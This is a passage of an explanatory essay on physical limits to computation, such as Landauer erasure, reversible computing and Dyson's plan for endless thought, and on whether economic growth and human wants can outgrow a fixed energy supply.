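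Lloyd's other bound is on memory. Matter with a given energy and volume has a finite number of distinguishable states, and the most bits it can store is the base-2 logarithm of that number. For one kilogram in one litre, the limit is about 10³¹ bits.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer. All its matter would have to become radiation and particles at more than 500 million degrees. Correcting errors would be harder still, because the computer would have to get rid of them as heat. A litre-sized cube at that temperature would radiate about as much power as the Sun and use up all the energy in its kilogram of matter in less than a billionth of a second.

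The speed bound limits only how fast a computer can operate. The computer must contain the energy E but does not use it up by computing, so this bound alone would allow endless operations. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, and that number rises with time. The memory bound limits how many distinct states a computer can have. A machine with N bits has 2ᴺ states, and after going through all of them it can only repeat itself.

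### Computing without erasing

Erasing information uses up energy, at least the Landauer limit for each bit. Ordinary computers erase information constantly. For example, a basic circuit called the AND gate takes in two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, you can't tell which of three possible input pairs produced it.

A reversible computer uses gates that keep enough information to recover their inputs. This soon fills its memory with intermediate results, but Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing information. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its workspace to the starting state. Only the answer takes up new memory. The computer still loses some energy to friction, but it loses less when it runs more slowly. In principle, designers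 could make the energy per step as small as they liked by running the computer slowly enough.

Errors spoil this. Heat occasionally flips a bit at random, and to correct it the computer has to find out which one flipped. The record of that error takes up memory until the computer erases it. If a fraction p of operations go wrong, and p is small, the least energy per operation is about

kT × p × (ln(1/p) + 1).

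A reversible computer that makes one error in every 10¹⁵ operations would use about one 20-trillionth as much energy per operation as erasing a bit takes. The starlight that Bostrom estimated could power 10⁸⁵ operations would power about 2 × 10⁹⁸ on such computers. The total is still finite, unless engineers can keep lowering the error rate for ever.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that a finite store of energy could support an unlimited amount of thought. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman's paper arguing that civilizations must end, explains Dyson's argument and then disputes it.

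Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. If so, a copy built to work at a lower temperature would have the same thoughts more slowly. Its speed and the energy each thought takes would both be proportional to its temperature T. The energy falls with temperature because each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, and getting rid of entropy takes less energy at lower temperatures. Power is speed times energy per thought, so it would be proportional to T². A mind that halved its temperature would think half as fast on a quarter of the power, and so have twice as many thoughts per joule.

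If the mind lets its temperature fall over time as t⁻ᵖ, its total thought is proportional to the integral of t⁻ᵖ, which grows without limit when p is at most 1. Its total energy use is proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which stays finite when p is more than 1/2. Any p above 1/2 and no greater than 1 therefore allows endless thought on finite energy.

Dyson saw a problem with this plan. The fastest rate at which matter can radiate heat falls as T³, while the heat the mind produces falls only as T², so below some temperature the mind would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. His solution was for the mind to hibernate, staying awake for a share of the time proportional to its temperature and radiating heat even while asleep. Average heat production then falls as T³ as well. Total thought becomes the integral of t⁻²ᵖ and total energy the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, so p has to lie between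 1/3 and 1/2 for thought to be unlimited and energy finite.

Progress would be very slow. If p is 0.4, total thought grows as t⁰·², so elapsed time must grow 32-fold for total thought to double. But by Dyson's estimate, a civilization as complex as ours could last forever on less energy than the Sun radiates in a day.

Krauss and Starkman's reply is strongest in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours appears to. If dark energy stays constant, space never cools below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because a faint background radiation remains at that temperature. A mind could get colder only by refrigeration, which would use more energy than the lower temperature saved. The energy needed per thought therefore stops falling, so a finite supply allows only a finite amount of thought.

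They also argue that the plan fails in any universe that expands for ever. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy to run. Any clock made of a finite number of particles will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. They also build on the point that a mind with a finite memory must keep erasing to take in anything new. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, and no finite system has infinitely many lower states to move through. A mind that took in nothing new might avoid this by shuffling the same data for ever, but they do not count that as life.

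These further arguments are less secure than the one about acceleration because they depend on what minds and clocks can be made of. Dyson later conceded the point for digital minds, which store information in separate states, but he still thought an analog mind might last forever if the expansion did not accelerate. The limit on total thought is therefore about as certain as the constancy of dark energy. It is also very distant, since Krauss and Starkman calculate that life with a metabolism like ours could in principle find enough energy for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

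### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, a civilization might get more computation from its energy by saving it for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue this in the paper that also estimated how much matter a civilization could gather. If the background radiation of space cools from today's 2.7 kelvin to 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Distances in the universe will eventually double every 12 billion years, and each doubling halves the temperature, so the wait would be about 1.2 trillion years. They suggest that advanced civilizations may already be waiting, which would explain why astronomers have never seen one.

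Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing. To clear its memory, a computer has to move the memory's disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and his colleagues assumed that the only place to put it is the background radiation, where the energy needed depends on the temperature. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state. Compressed gas, for example, can absorb disorder as it expands. A computer can transfer one bit of disorder to such matter for each bit it erases, and this ratio doesn't improve as the universe cools.

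The reply seems right. Sandberg and his colleagues gave no detailed model of how the gain would arise, and Bennett, Hanson and Riedel built one to locate the mistake. Their point also implies that the ceiling on computation ultimately depends on the supply of order, and energy is only one way to obtain it. The order within reach is finite too, so a limit remains even though the reply removes the reason to wait.

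The next table compares the limits for the reachable universe. The first row uses all the energy in its matter, and the others use the starlight in Bostrom's estimate.

| Computers | What is limited | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Lloyd's speed bound | Rate | 2 × 10¹⁰³ operations a second | All matter becomes computers |
| Erasing a bit at every step, at room temperature | Total | 10⁸⁵ operations | No reversible computing |
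| Reversible, at room temperature | Total | 2 × 10⁹⁸ operations | One error in 10¹⁵ operations |
| Erasing a bit at every step, at 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | Total | 10¹¹⁷ operations | Energy stays in storage for over a trillion years |

The totals differ by a factor of 10³² for the same amount of energy, so we can infer very little about how much thinking a given number of joules can support without specifying the computer.

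### Complexity that rises and then falls

Physicists have also suggested that complexity has a natural peak. When cream is first poured gently onto coffee, the cup is easy to describe, with a white layer above a black one. As the two mix, tendrils of cream curl through the coffee and the pattern becomes complicated. Once they are fully mixed, the cup is easy to describe again because it is uniformly brown. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls.

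Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tested this in 2014 with a simple simulation. They filled the top half of a grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee, and let neighbouring particles swap places at random. To measure complexity, they blurred the picture so that only large-scale patterns remained, then compressed the image file. The more pattern the image contains, the larger the compressed file. The file did grow and then shrink, and its peak size was roughly proportional to the width of the grid. For a second version, in which particles could move through each other freely, they proved that complexity never becomes large, although entropy still rises.

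So rising entropy alone does not produce complexity; how the parts interact also matters. The rise and fall in the first version has been shown numerically but not proved, and it depends on how much the picture is blurred. It also applies to a closed system, whereas the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat, so its complexity need not decline while the Sun shines. The universe has no outside supply of energy, and once its entropy reaches a maximum it can contain no lasting structures. That limits how long complexity can last, but not how high it can rise before then.

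Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, applies the idea to human history and suggests that society is near its peak now. He treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, a link he admits is not rigorous. He then lists 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to artificial intelligence, and assumes that all are equally important. The increase in complexity at each one is then

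ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the number of years until the next. A short gap therefore means a large increase. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 values and gets a close match. The curve peaks around the arrival of AI, and he expects the next milestone, around 2050, to add less.

None of the 13 values shows a decline. The gaps between milestones shrink from 400,000 years to 28 and never lengthen, so the falling half of the curve is extrapolation. The evidence of a slowdown comes from only the last two gaps. On average, each earlier gap was a little less than half as long as the one before it. But the gap after nuclear energy and the transistor was 46 years, the same as the one before it, and the gap between the internet and AI was 28. The lengths of these two gaps depend on which inventions Modis groups together and how he dates them.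 If he had dated the internet milestone to 1975, for example, the gap before it would have been about 26 years and the gap after it 48, and the peak would have come earlier.

Modis's curve shows how much complexity each milestone adds. If those additions shrank but stayed above zero, society would still become more complex with every milestone, but more slowly.

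## Whether economic value can outgrow energy use

Complexity has no agreed measure, but economic output has one, GDP, and statisticians have recorded it alongside energy use for decades. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, connects the two. For small changes,

growth in energy use = growth in output − yearly fall in intensity.

When energy intensity (the energy used per unit of output) falls, output grows faster than energy use, which economists call relative decoupling. They call the decoupling absolute if intensity falls fast enough to keep energy use flat or declining as output grows. Once energy use reaches a fixed limit, the economy can keep growing only through absolute decoupling.

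### The world's record

World energy intensity has fallen by about 1.1% a year since around 1960, according to the curve Murphy fits in his 2022 article. Energy use grew by about 2% a year, so output grew by about 3%. This relative decoupling has lasted for decades, but world energy use has fallen only briefly, mostly in recessions.

The decline in energy intensity has varied in pace but has not clearly sped up. Intensity fell by 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2010, according to *Energy Efficiency*, from the World Bank's ESMAP programme. It fell by about 2% a year in the 2010s and has fallen by 1.3% a year since 2019, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). In 2025 the decline returned to nearly 2%. Output grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy demand by 1.3%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

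The world would have needed to cut energy intensity by about 3% in 2025 to hold energy use flat. Nearly 200 governments agreed in 2023 to aim for cuts of 4% a year by 2030. If they managed it and output kept growing at 3.1%, energy use would shrink by about 1% a year.

In the long run, the source of these gains matters more than their speed. Haberl et al. (2020) reviewed 835 papers on decoupling and found that GDP has not decoupled, even relatively, from useful exergy, the part of energy that does work or provides heat where people need it. GDP has decoupled from primary energy largely because people have become better at turning fuel into useful exergy. That improvement has a limit, because conversion efficiency cannot exceed 100%.

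If about a third of primary energy now does something useful, conversion efficiency can improve threefold at most. At 1.1% a year, it would reach that limit in a century. The possible improvement is somewhat larger if we measure efficiency by exergy, because lukewarm air in a house contains very little exergy. Either way, GDP could keep growing on a fixed energy supply only if it eventually decoupled from useful exergy, which it has not yet done.

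### Countries that grew without using more energy

Some countries have achieved absolute decoupling. Ritchie (2021), in *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use*, shows that Sweden's GDP per person has risen substantially since 1995 while its energy use per person has barely changed. Energy use also stayed flat or fell in Britain, Germany, Denmark and Switzerland as their economies grew.

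These countries might simply have moved their factories abroad. To check, researchers calculate a country's energy footprint, the energy used worldwide to make what its residents consume. The correction can be large. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) puts the British footprint in 2012 at 255 gigajoules per person (8,100 watts), and producers used 1.3 times as much of that energy abroad as in Britain. But Ritchie finds that footprints have also levelled off or fallen in many countries, including Sweden, so relocation cannot explain all of the decoupling.

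Outsourcing does explain some of the decoupling. Kulionis and Wood (2020), in *Explaining decoupling in high income countries*, tracked the energy footprints of Denmark, Britain, France and the United States from 1970 to 2009. Falling energy intensity reduced the footprints, while rising consumption per person increased them. Shifts in where goods were made had almost no effect at first, but after 1995 they added about 0.5% a year. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland, one of Ritchie's examples, in which outsourcing accounted for much of the apparent decoupling.

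Slow economic growth may explain another part. Heydenreich (2024), in *Trade and decoupling of fossil fuel use embedded in EU consumption*, finds that the European Union's fossil fuel footprint fell between 2000 and 2014, but mostly after the 2008 financial crisis. Fuel burned in the final stage of production fell by almost 25%. Fuel burned earlier in the supply chain fell by only about 5%, and almost half of it was burned outside the EU. These figures cover only fossil fuels, so replacing coal with wind power would reduce them even if Europeans used as much energy as before.

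The physicist Jacques Treiner, in *Globally, no decoupling is expected between GDP and energy consumption*, expects other countries to use the energy that rich countries save, partly to make goods for those rich countries. The national records show that a rich economy can grow for a few decades without using more energy. They are much weaker evidence about the world economy, which cannot move its manufacturing abroad, or about growth over centuries.

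### The rebound effect

Making machines more efficient does not always save energy. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because cheaper power led people to use much more of it. Economists now call the lost part of the saving the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

With a rebound of 30%, people save 70% of the energy that engineers expected them to save. If the rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, as Jevons thought it had for coal.

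Smil considers large rebounds normal. A review of his book *Growth* in The New Atlantis recounts two of his examples. People responded to 150 years of better lamps by lighting more things, and carmakers used much of the improvement in engines to make cars bigger and more powerful. The review counters that people will not want ever larger cars and houses, so rebounds should shrink as countries get richer.

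In a 2007 study, Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender measured the effect for American driving. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so they used data from every state for 1966 to 2001 to estimate how much further people drove when the fuel cost per mile fell. The rebound was 4.5% within a year and 22% in the long run. It fell as incomes rose, and by 1997–2001 the long-run figure was about 11%. This supports the review's prediction, but only for one use of energy. People also spend the money they save on fuel on other things that take energy to make. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

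The 1.1% yearly fall in world energy intensity already includes rebound, so there is no reason to subtract it again when projecting that trend. If energy use had reached a fixed limit, rebound would increase output rather than total energy use, because when one machine became more efficient, people would use the energy it saved to produce something else.

### Murphy's argument from prices

Murphy argues that economic growth must stop soon after growth in energy use does. In an earlier version of this argument, his blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he divides the gap between economic growth and energy growth into efficiency gains and "everything else", mostly services such as finance. In 2022 he puts a limit on each.

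Efficiency gains will run out within about a century. LED lamps produce ten times as much light per watt as incandescent bulbs and are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Murphy expects most technologies to improve by much less than a factor of ten.

Murphy uses prices to argue that the rest of the economy must stop growing too. He supposes that half of the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and that the other half consists of activities that use hardly any, such as counselling, gambling and trading art. If the whole economy keeps growing at 2.3% a year, it becomes ten times larger each century, but the physical part stays the same size. Its share of spending falls from 50% to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Eventually all the world's food, energy and materials would cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes.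 Murphy thinks this is absurd for things nobody can live without, because one person could then afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their share can't fall below some minimum, and that economic growth ends when it reaches that level.

He expects this to happen within a century of the end of physical growth. In one illustration, he assumes that non-physical activities can never exceed 75% of the economy. If their share starts at 50%, the economy would double once and then stop growing, which takes 30 years at 2.3% annual growth. He admits that the 75% limit is arbitrary.

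The single buyer is a much more distant prospect than Murphy's percentages suggest. A person with an average income receives about one eight-billionth of the world's total, so the physical share has to fall that far before such a person could buy everything. This takes

t = ln(0.5 × 8 × 10⁹) / 0.023 ≈ 960 years.

Someone with a million times the average income could afford it after 360 years. A government spending 5% of world output could afford it after one century.

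Cornering the energy supply would also cost more than today's price suggests. That price reflects what people will pay for the least important unit they use, such as heating a spare room. A buyer who tried to take everything would soon be bidding against people who needed energy for hospitals and food, and the price would soar long before the buyer had it all. Because sunlight arrives continuously, the buyer would have to keep outbidding everyone year after year.

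Essential goods can be very cheap. Air costs nothing, and farming accounts for only about 4% of world output although everyone has to eat. Murphy could fairly reply that air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants, whereas he is describing a fixed supply of energy and growing demand. The price of energy would then depend on how easily people can produce what they want without using more energy.

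The more serious problem is that a floor on energy's share of spending would not stop growth. In the dinner dialogue, Murphy's economist agrees to a floor of 1% of GDP. Murphy concludes that any further growth would only push up energy prices and cause inflation. But statisticians calculate real growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. If energy supply is fixed, energy stays at 1% of spending and everything else grows by 2.3% a year, real output grows by

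0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 2.3% ≈ 2.28% a year.

Energy gets more expensive relative to other goods, but the extra output is real. A floor on energy's share of the economy would therefore barely slow growth. To show that growth must stop, Murphy needs to show that the rest of the economy cannot keep growing on a fixed amount of energy.

### Growth from ideas

Economists usually answer that growth comes from better ideas. Smith, for example, argues that growth often means using fewer resources. Paul Romer's theory explains why ideas can have such large effects. Only one person can burn a given litre of petrol, but any number of people can use the same recipe or design without wearing it out.

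The economist at Murphy's dinner suggests an extreme case in which people live in virtual mansions and visit Paris without leaving their chairs. Murphy objects that each of them might need a supercomputer, and that the one at his university uses 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much power as a human body. But physics doesn't require that much power, since a dreaming brain produces a fairly convincing world on about 20 watts. Murphy also expects many people to refuse to live this way. That would keep the world's energy use above some minimum, but it would not stop output from growing among everyone else.

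Ideas have limits of their own, though. Smith reports that the growth theorist Chad Jones expects slower population growth to hold back the economy, because fewer people means fewer researchers. In Jones's models, productivity A grows at a rate proportional to

R / A^β,

where R is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If R stays constant, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β). Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is about 3 for the American economy. Productivity would then grow with the cube root of time, so each doubling would take seven times as long as all the research before it. Productivity would rise forever, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

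Jones sees AI scientists as the only solution. They would need energy, so a fixed supply could run only a limited number of them at any given level of efficiency. Simple models of this kind also leave energy out of production, so they cannot show whether ideas can make up for a fixed energy supply.

### How easily other inputs replace energy

A standard formula in economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, puts energy back in. Let Y be output, E energy, B the efficiency with which people use energy, and X all other inputs, including machines, labour and knowledge. Then

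Y = [(1 − s)X^ρ + s(BE)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

If we set Y, X, B and E to 1 today, s is energy's present share of spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms replace energy with other inputs. If energy's relative price rises by 1%, firms use about σ% less energy relative to other inputs.

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. As X grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks to nothing and Y approaches

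BE × (1 / s)^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is below 1 and both energy and efficiency have a maximum, output has one too, however many machines and ideas people add. Energy's share of spending rises towards 100% as output approaches that maximum, the opposite of what Murphy describes. When σ equals 1, production always needs some energy, but output can grow without limit on a fixed amount of it. When σ is above 1, the formula allows production with no energy at all, which contradicts physics.

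The next table shows the ceiling if energy accounts for 5% of spending today and its supply stays at the present level. The last column assumes efficiency triples and growth continues at 2.3% until the economy reaches the ceiling. Actual growth would slow earlier, so the ceiling would take longer to reach.

| Elasticity σ | Highest output, as a multiple of today's | Highest output if efficiency triples | Shortest time to reach it |
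|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 3.2 | 50 years |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 80 years |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 180 years |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 570 years |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | – |

A modest change in σ turns a ceiling that today's children might live to see into one that hardly matters. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated in 2021, from American data, that σ is about 0.02 within a single year. A factory can do little with its existing machines when energy becomes expensive, but over decades firms invent and buy machines that need less of it. Hassler and his co-authors find that energy-saving innovation sped up after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In the formula, this innovation raises B, and the ceiling rises for as long as B can keep rising.

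For heating and transport, B clearly has a limit. Whether it has one for the economy as a whole is harder to say, because B also rises when people spend more on music lessons and less on steel. A constant σ is also a simplifying assumption, since replacing energy may be fairly easy now and become much harder as more processes approach their physical minimum energy use.

Economists argued over this in the 1970s, when Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz built models in which growth could continue despite a finite stock of resources. Solow wrote in 1974 that if other inputs can easily replace natural resources, running out of them is "just an event, not a catastrophe". He also accepted that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resources has a maximum not far above its present level. He thought the evidence pointed to easy substitution.

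Georgescu-Roegen called this a conjuring trick. Machines and workers take energy and materials to make and maintain, so people cannot keep adding them while energy use stays fixed. In 1997, his student Herman Daly compared the economy in Solow's model to a cook who bakes a bigger cake by stirring faster in a larger kitchen, without more flour or eggs. Stiglitz replied that the models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years, and that nobody took their infinite time horizon seriously.

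That reply is largely a concession to Georgescu-Roegen and Daly about the long run. They are right that people cannot build unlimited numbers of machines from limited energy and materials. Their objection is weaker for ideas, because people can improve a design without making the product heavier. The remaining dispute is over how much more valuable a fixed amount of matter and energy can become through better arrangement alone.

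### Value per atom

Two well-known calculations suggest that economic growth must have some limit. In a 2009 blog post, *Limits to Growth*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined the world economy doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, which would make it 10²⁰⁰ times larger. The Galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

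Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a slower rate of 2% a year in *This Can't Go On* (2021). At that rate, output would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's after 8,200 years. Even if people used every atom in the Galaxy, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. After 10,000 years, output would be 10⁸⁶ times today's, or 10¹⁶ of today's world economies per atom.

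A comparison with computing gives a similar result. Bostrom estimated that all the starlight in the reachable universe could power 10⁸⁵ computer operations. If the economy grew at 2% a year until the year 12,000, and people could use all of those operations in that one year, each would need to be worth about ten times what the whole world now produces in a year. Reversible computers would allow far more operations, but about 1,500 more years of growth at 2% would bring the value per operation back to the same level.

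The best reply is that real GDP is not a physical quantity, so a huge GDP does not require a huge amount of anything physical. Statisticians compare each year's goods with those of the year before, then multiply the yearly changes together. If people will pay 2% more for this year's improved dessert than for last year's, its measured quantity rises by 2%, even if the cook used the same ingredients. This makes 2% annual growth for 10,000 years sound far less absurd than fitting 10¹⁶ economies in an atom, because it means only 10,000 small improvements in a row.

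Comparing distant years directly can produce even stranger ratios. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably have cured, but no amount of money could have bought the drug then. For someone in his position, today's goods would be worth infinitely more than those of 1836, even though they contain a finite quantity of atoms.

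Murphy accepts part of this reply. After the dinner he conceded that people could keep improving their lives with the same energy and the same GDP, perhaps for thousands of years, although he doubted they could do so at 2% a year. He calls such improvement "development" and reserves "growth" for GDP. But statisticians try to include better quality in real GDP, so some of what he calls development would count as growth.

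Even if economic value can outgrow energy use, it cannot grow forever. A finite amount of matter has a finite number of possible arrangements, so people would eventually run out of improvements. The number of arrangements is so large that this limit doesn't help predict when growth would end, and people would probably stop noticing or caring about the differences long before reaching it.

It also weakens the link between output and satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 of its maximum, and so on, with each doubling of measured output. At 2% annual growth, people would be more than 99.9% satisfied after about 320 years. They could still prefer each year's goods to the previous year's and pay 2% more for them. GDP would then keep growing exponentially for as long as the improvements lasted, even though satisfaction hardly changed.

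## Whether wants have a limit

"Wants are infinite" can mean that people always prefer more to less, that their satisfaction keeps rising without levelling off as they get more resources, or that new kinds of wants keep appearing. Economists usually assume only the first, which they call non-satiation. That claim is easy to believe but gives little support to the argument about energy, because people who always prefer more can still be almost perfectly satisfied with a finite supply.

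### Preferring more without missing much

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a higher number to whatever a person prefers. Suppose someone's satisfaction from x kilowatts is

u(x) = x / (x + h),

where h is the amount that gives half of the greatest possible satisfaction. More energy always increases u, but u never reaches 1. If h is one kilowatt, 10 kilowatts give 91% satisfaction and 999 give 99.9%. If 10 billion people shared the Sun's output, each would have 38 trillion kilowatts and fall short of full satisfaction by less than one part in 10 trillion. They would still accept another kilowatt if someone offered it.

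Now suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of x. Every doubling of energy then adds the same amount of satisfaction, however much the person already has. An equal share of the Sun's output is about 44 doublings above today's 2.3 kilowatts. Because the logarithm has no upper bound, a person with this utility function is never nearly satisfied.

Both functions lead people to choose more energy over less every time, so gambles are more informative than ordinary choices. Someone with the bounded function and 10 kilowatts would never accept more than a 9% chance of losing everything, whatever the prize. Someone whose satisfaction grew as the square root of energy would accept a 90% chance of losing everything if the prize were more than 100 times what they had. Few people would take that bet, but this is weak evidence that their wants are bounded. Logarithmic satisfaction also has no limit, yet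 people with it would refuse the bet because losing everything would be infinitely bad for them.

Bain and Bongiorno argue that most people's wants are limited. They asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to picture their ideal life and choose a lottery prize to go with it, from $10,000 to $100 billion. In most of the countries, the majority chose $10 million or less. A person spending $10 million over 50 years would use about 33 kilowatts, at the energy the world now uses per dollar of output. If 10 billion people lived like that, they would use 17 times as much energy as the world does today, which is still a negligible fraction of the Sun's output. But respondents could only picture goods they had heard of, and in every country a minority wanted the largest prize.

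### Keynes and positional goods

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought some needs have a limit and others may not. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them makes them feel superior to others. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would rather spend further effort on something other than making money. Relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

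Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and he thought a 15-hour working week might then be enough. Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees there still work 35 hours a week or more. They evidently prefer extra income to extra leisure. This could be because their wants are limited but still far from satisfied, because they compete for status, or because their wants have no limit.

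Fred Hirsch, another British economist, explored the rivalry in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He called a good positional if it is scarce for social reasons, so that one person's gain is another's loss. Examples are a senior job, a degree that impresses employers because few applicants have one, and a cottage with no other cottages in sight. He compared people seeking such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

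No amount of energy can relieve this kind of scarcity, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth however much energy is available. People may still use energy to compete for rank, for instance by buying larger houses and private jets. If satisfaction depends only on a person's energy use divided by the average, each person gains by using more, so demand has no natural stopping point. But nobody is better off if everyone's use rises by the same proportion.

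Rivalry does not have to take this form. Chess players compete fiercely for ratings with almost no energy. A standard model also suggests a limit on what contestants will spend. Suppose n equally matched people compete for a prize worth V to each, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If everyone spends the amount that is best for them given what the others spend, the total is

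V(n − 1) / n.

When many rivals compete for a prize, together they spend nearly its full value, but no more. People may value the prize more as they get richer, so competition for it can use more energy as the supply grows.

### How much energy well-being takes

Researchers have better data on absolute needs. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), the earth scientist Rob Jackson and colleagues compared energy use per person with nine measures of health, prosperity and the environment in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018. They looked for the best performance that countries had achieved at each level of energy use. On eight measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, the best performance improved steeply and then levelled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules of primary energy per person a year (320 to 2,400 watts). Five of the eight levelled off by 30 gigajoules.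 The ninth, air quality, kept improving up to 125 gigajoules (4,000 watts).

The world averaged 79 gigajoules of energy per person in 2018. Jackson and his colleagues calculate that this amount, shared equally, could let everyone reach at least 95% of the best performance on all nine measures if nothing else held them back. Americans averaged 284 gigajoules, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022).

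These are the results of the best performers, such as Malta, Sri Lanka and Cuba. They show how much a country can achieve with little energy when other things go well, but not how much a typical country would gain from using more. Some of the levelling off also comes from the measures themselves, since no country can provide sanitation to more than 100% of its people or reduce infant mortality below zero.

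A different method is to list what people need and add up the energy required to provide it. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) does this for the whole world, with estimates for 2050. It allows each person 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of water a day, four kilograms of new clothes a year and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel, as well as food, schools and hospitals. Households of four share a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. With the most efficient technology, this would take 15.3 gigajoules of final energy per person a year, or about 490 watts. Final energy is what reaches users, after losses in power stations and refineries. More generous allowances and less advanced technology together raise the figure to about 40 gigajoules, or 1,300 watts.

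Countries' energy use per person usually keeps growing after it is high enough for decent living. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) estimates that decent living takes 22 gigajoules of final energy per person with current technology, while average use is 55. It also estimates how high each country's average use would have to be for the poorest tenth of its residents to have enough for decent living. Between 1990 and 2015, energy use per person grew four times as fast in countries above this threshold as in those below it. Measuring growth in gigajoules rather than percentages exaggerates the difference, because countries above the threshold started with higher energy use, but about two-thirds of them were still increasing their use.

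*Socio-economic conditions for meeting human needs at low energy use* treats the levelling off as a sign that needs can be fully met. That is reasonable for needs such as nutrition and shelter, but people also want things beyond those needs. *Household energy-saving behavior, its consumption, and life satisfaction in 37 countries* reports that households using more energy were more satisfied with life even in rich countries, although the link was less than a third as strong there as elsewhere. Other differences between households might explain part of the link.

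National plateaus also cannot show what people will want in future. In 1850 the world used a little over 20 gigajoules per person. A comparison of countries at that time could have shown how much coal it took to keep a family warm, but not how much energy people would later use for air travel or air conditioning. Apart from a few small countries, today's data end at roughly 10 kilowatts per person, so they cannot show what people would do with a megawatt.

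### Income and happiness

Happiness levels off less clearly as income rises than it seems to as energy use rises. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) compared 155 countries and found that people's ratings of their lives rose roughly in line with the logarithm of GDP per person. Among countries above $15,000 per person, ratings rose by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary within a country) with each doubling of GDP. Among poorer countries, they rose by 0.17. A logarithmic curve looks as if it levels off when plotted on an ordinary scale, which may explain part of the contrast with the energy studies. Some rich countries have also increased their incomes without using more energy.

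In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed Americans had sent from their phones. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers worked together to reanalyse those reports in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, and that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people.

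Even that plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold and found no strong evidence of one. Another researcher had placed a plateau for the whole group at $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, show that this plateau disappears if the fitted line has to be continuous and can't jump at the threshold. With a continuous line, the best-fitting threshold is $500,000, but the data include only one income bracket above that, so they can't establish a plateau there.

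The effect of income on happiness is small. In the 2023 analysis, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If the logarithmic pattern continued, another five points would require a household income of about $4 million a year, and five more about $70 million. The gap is larger for life satisfaction, which is how people judge their lives as a whole. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth found that people on low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7 and very wealthy people close to 6. He does not claim that money caused the whole difference.

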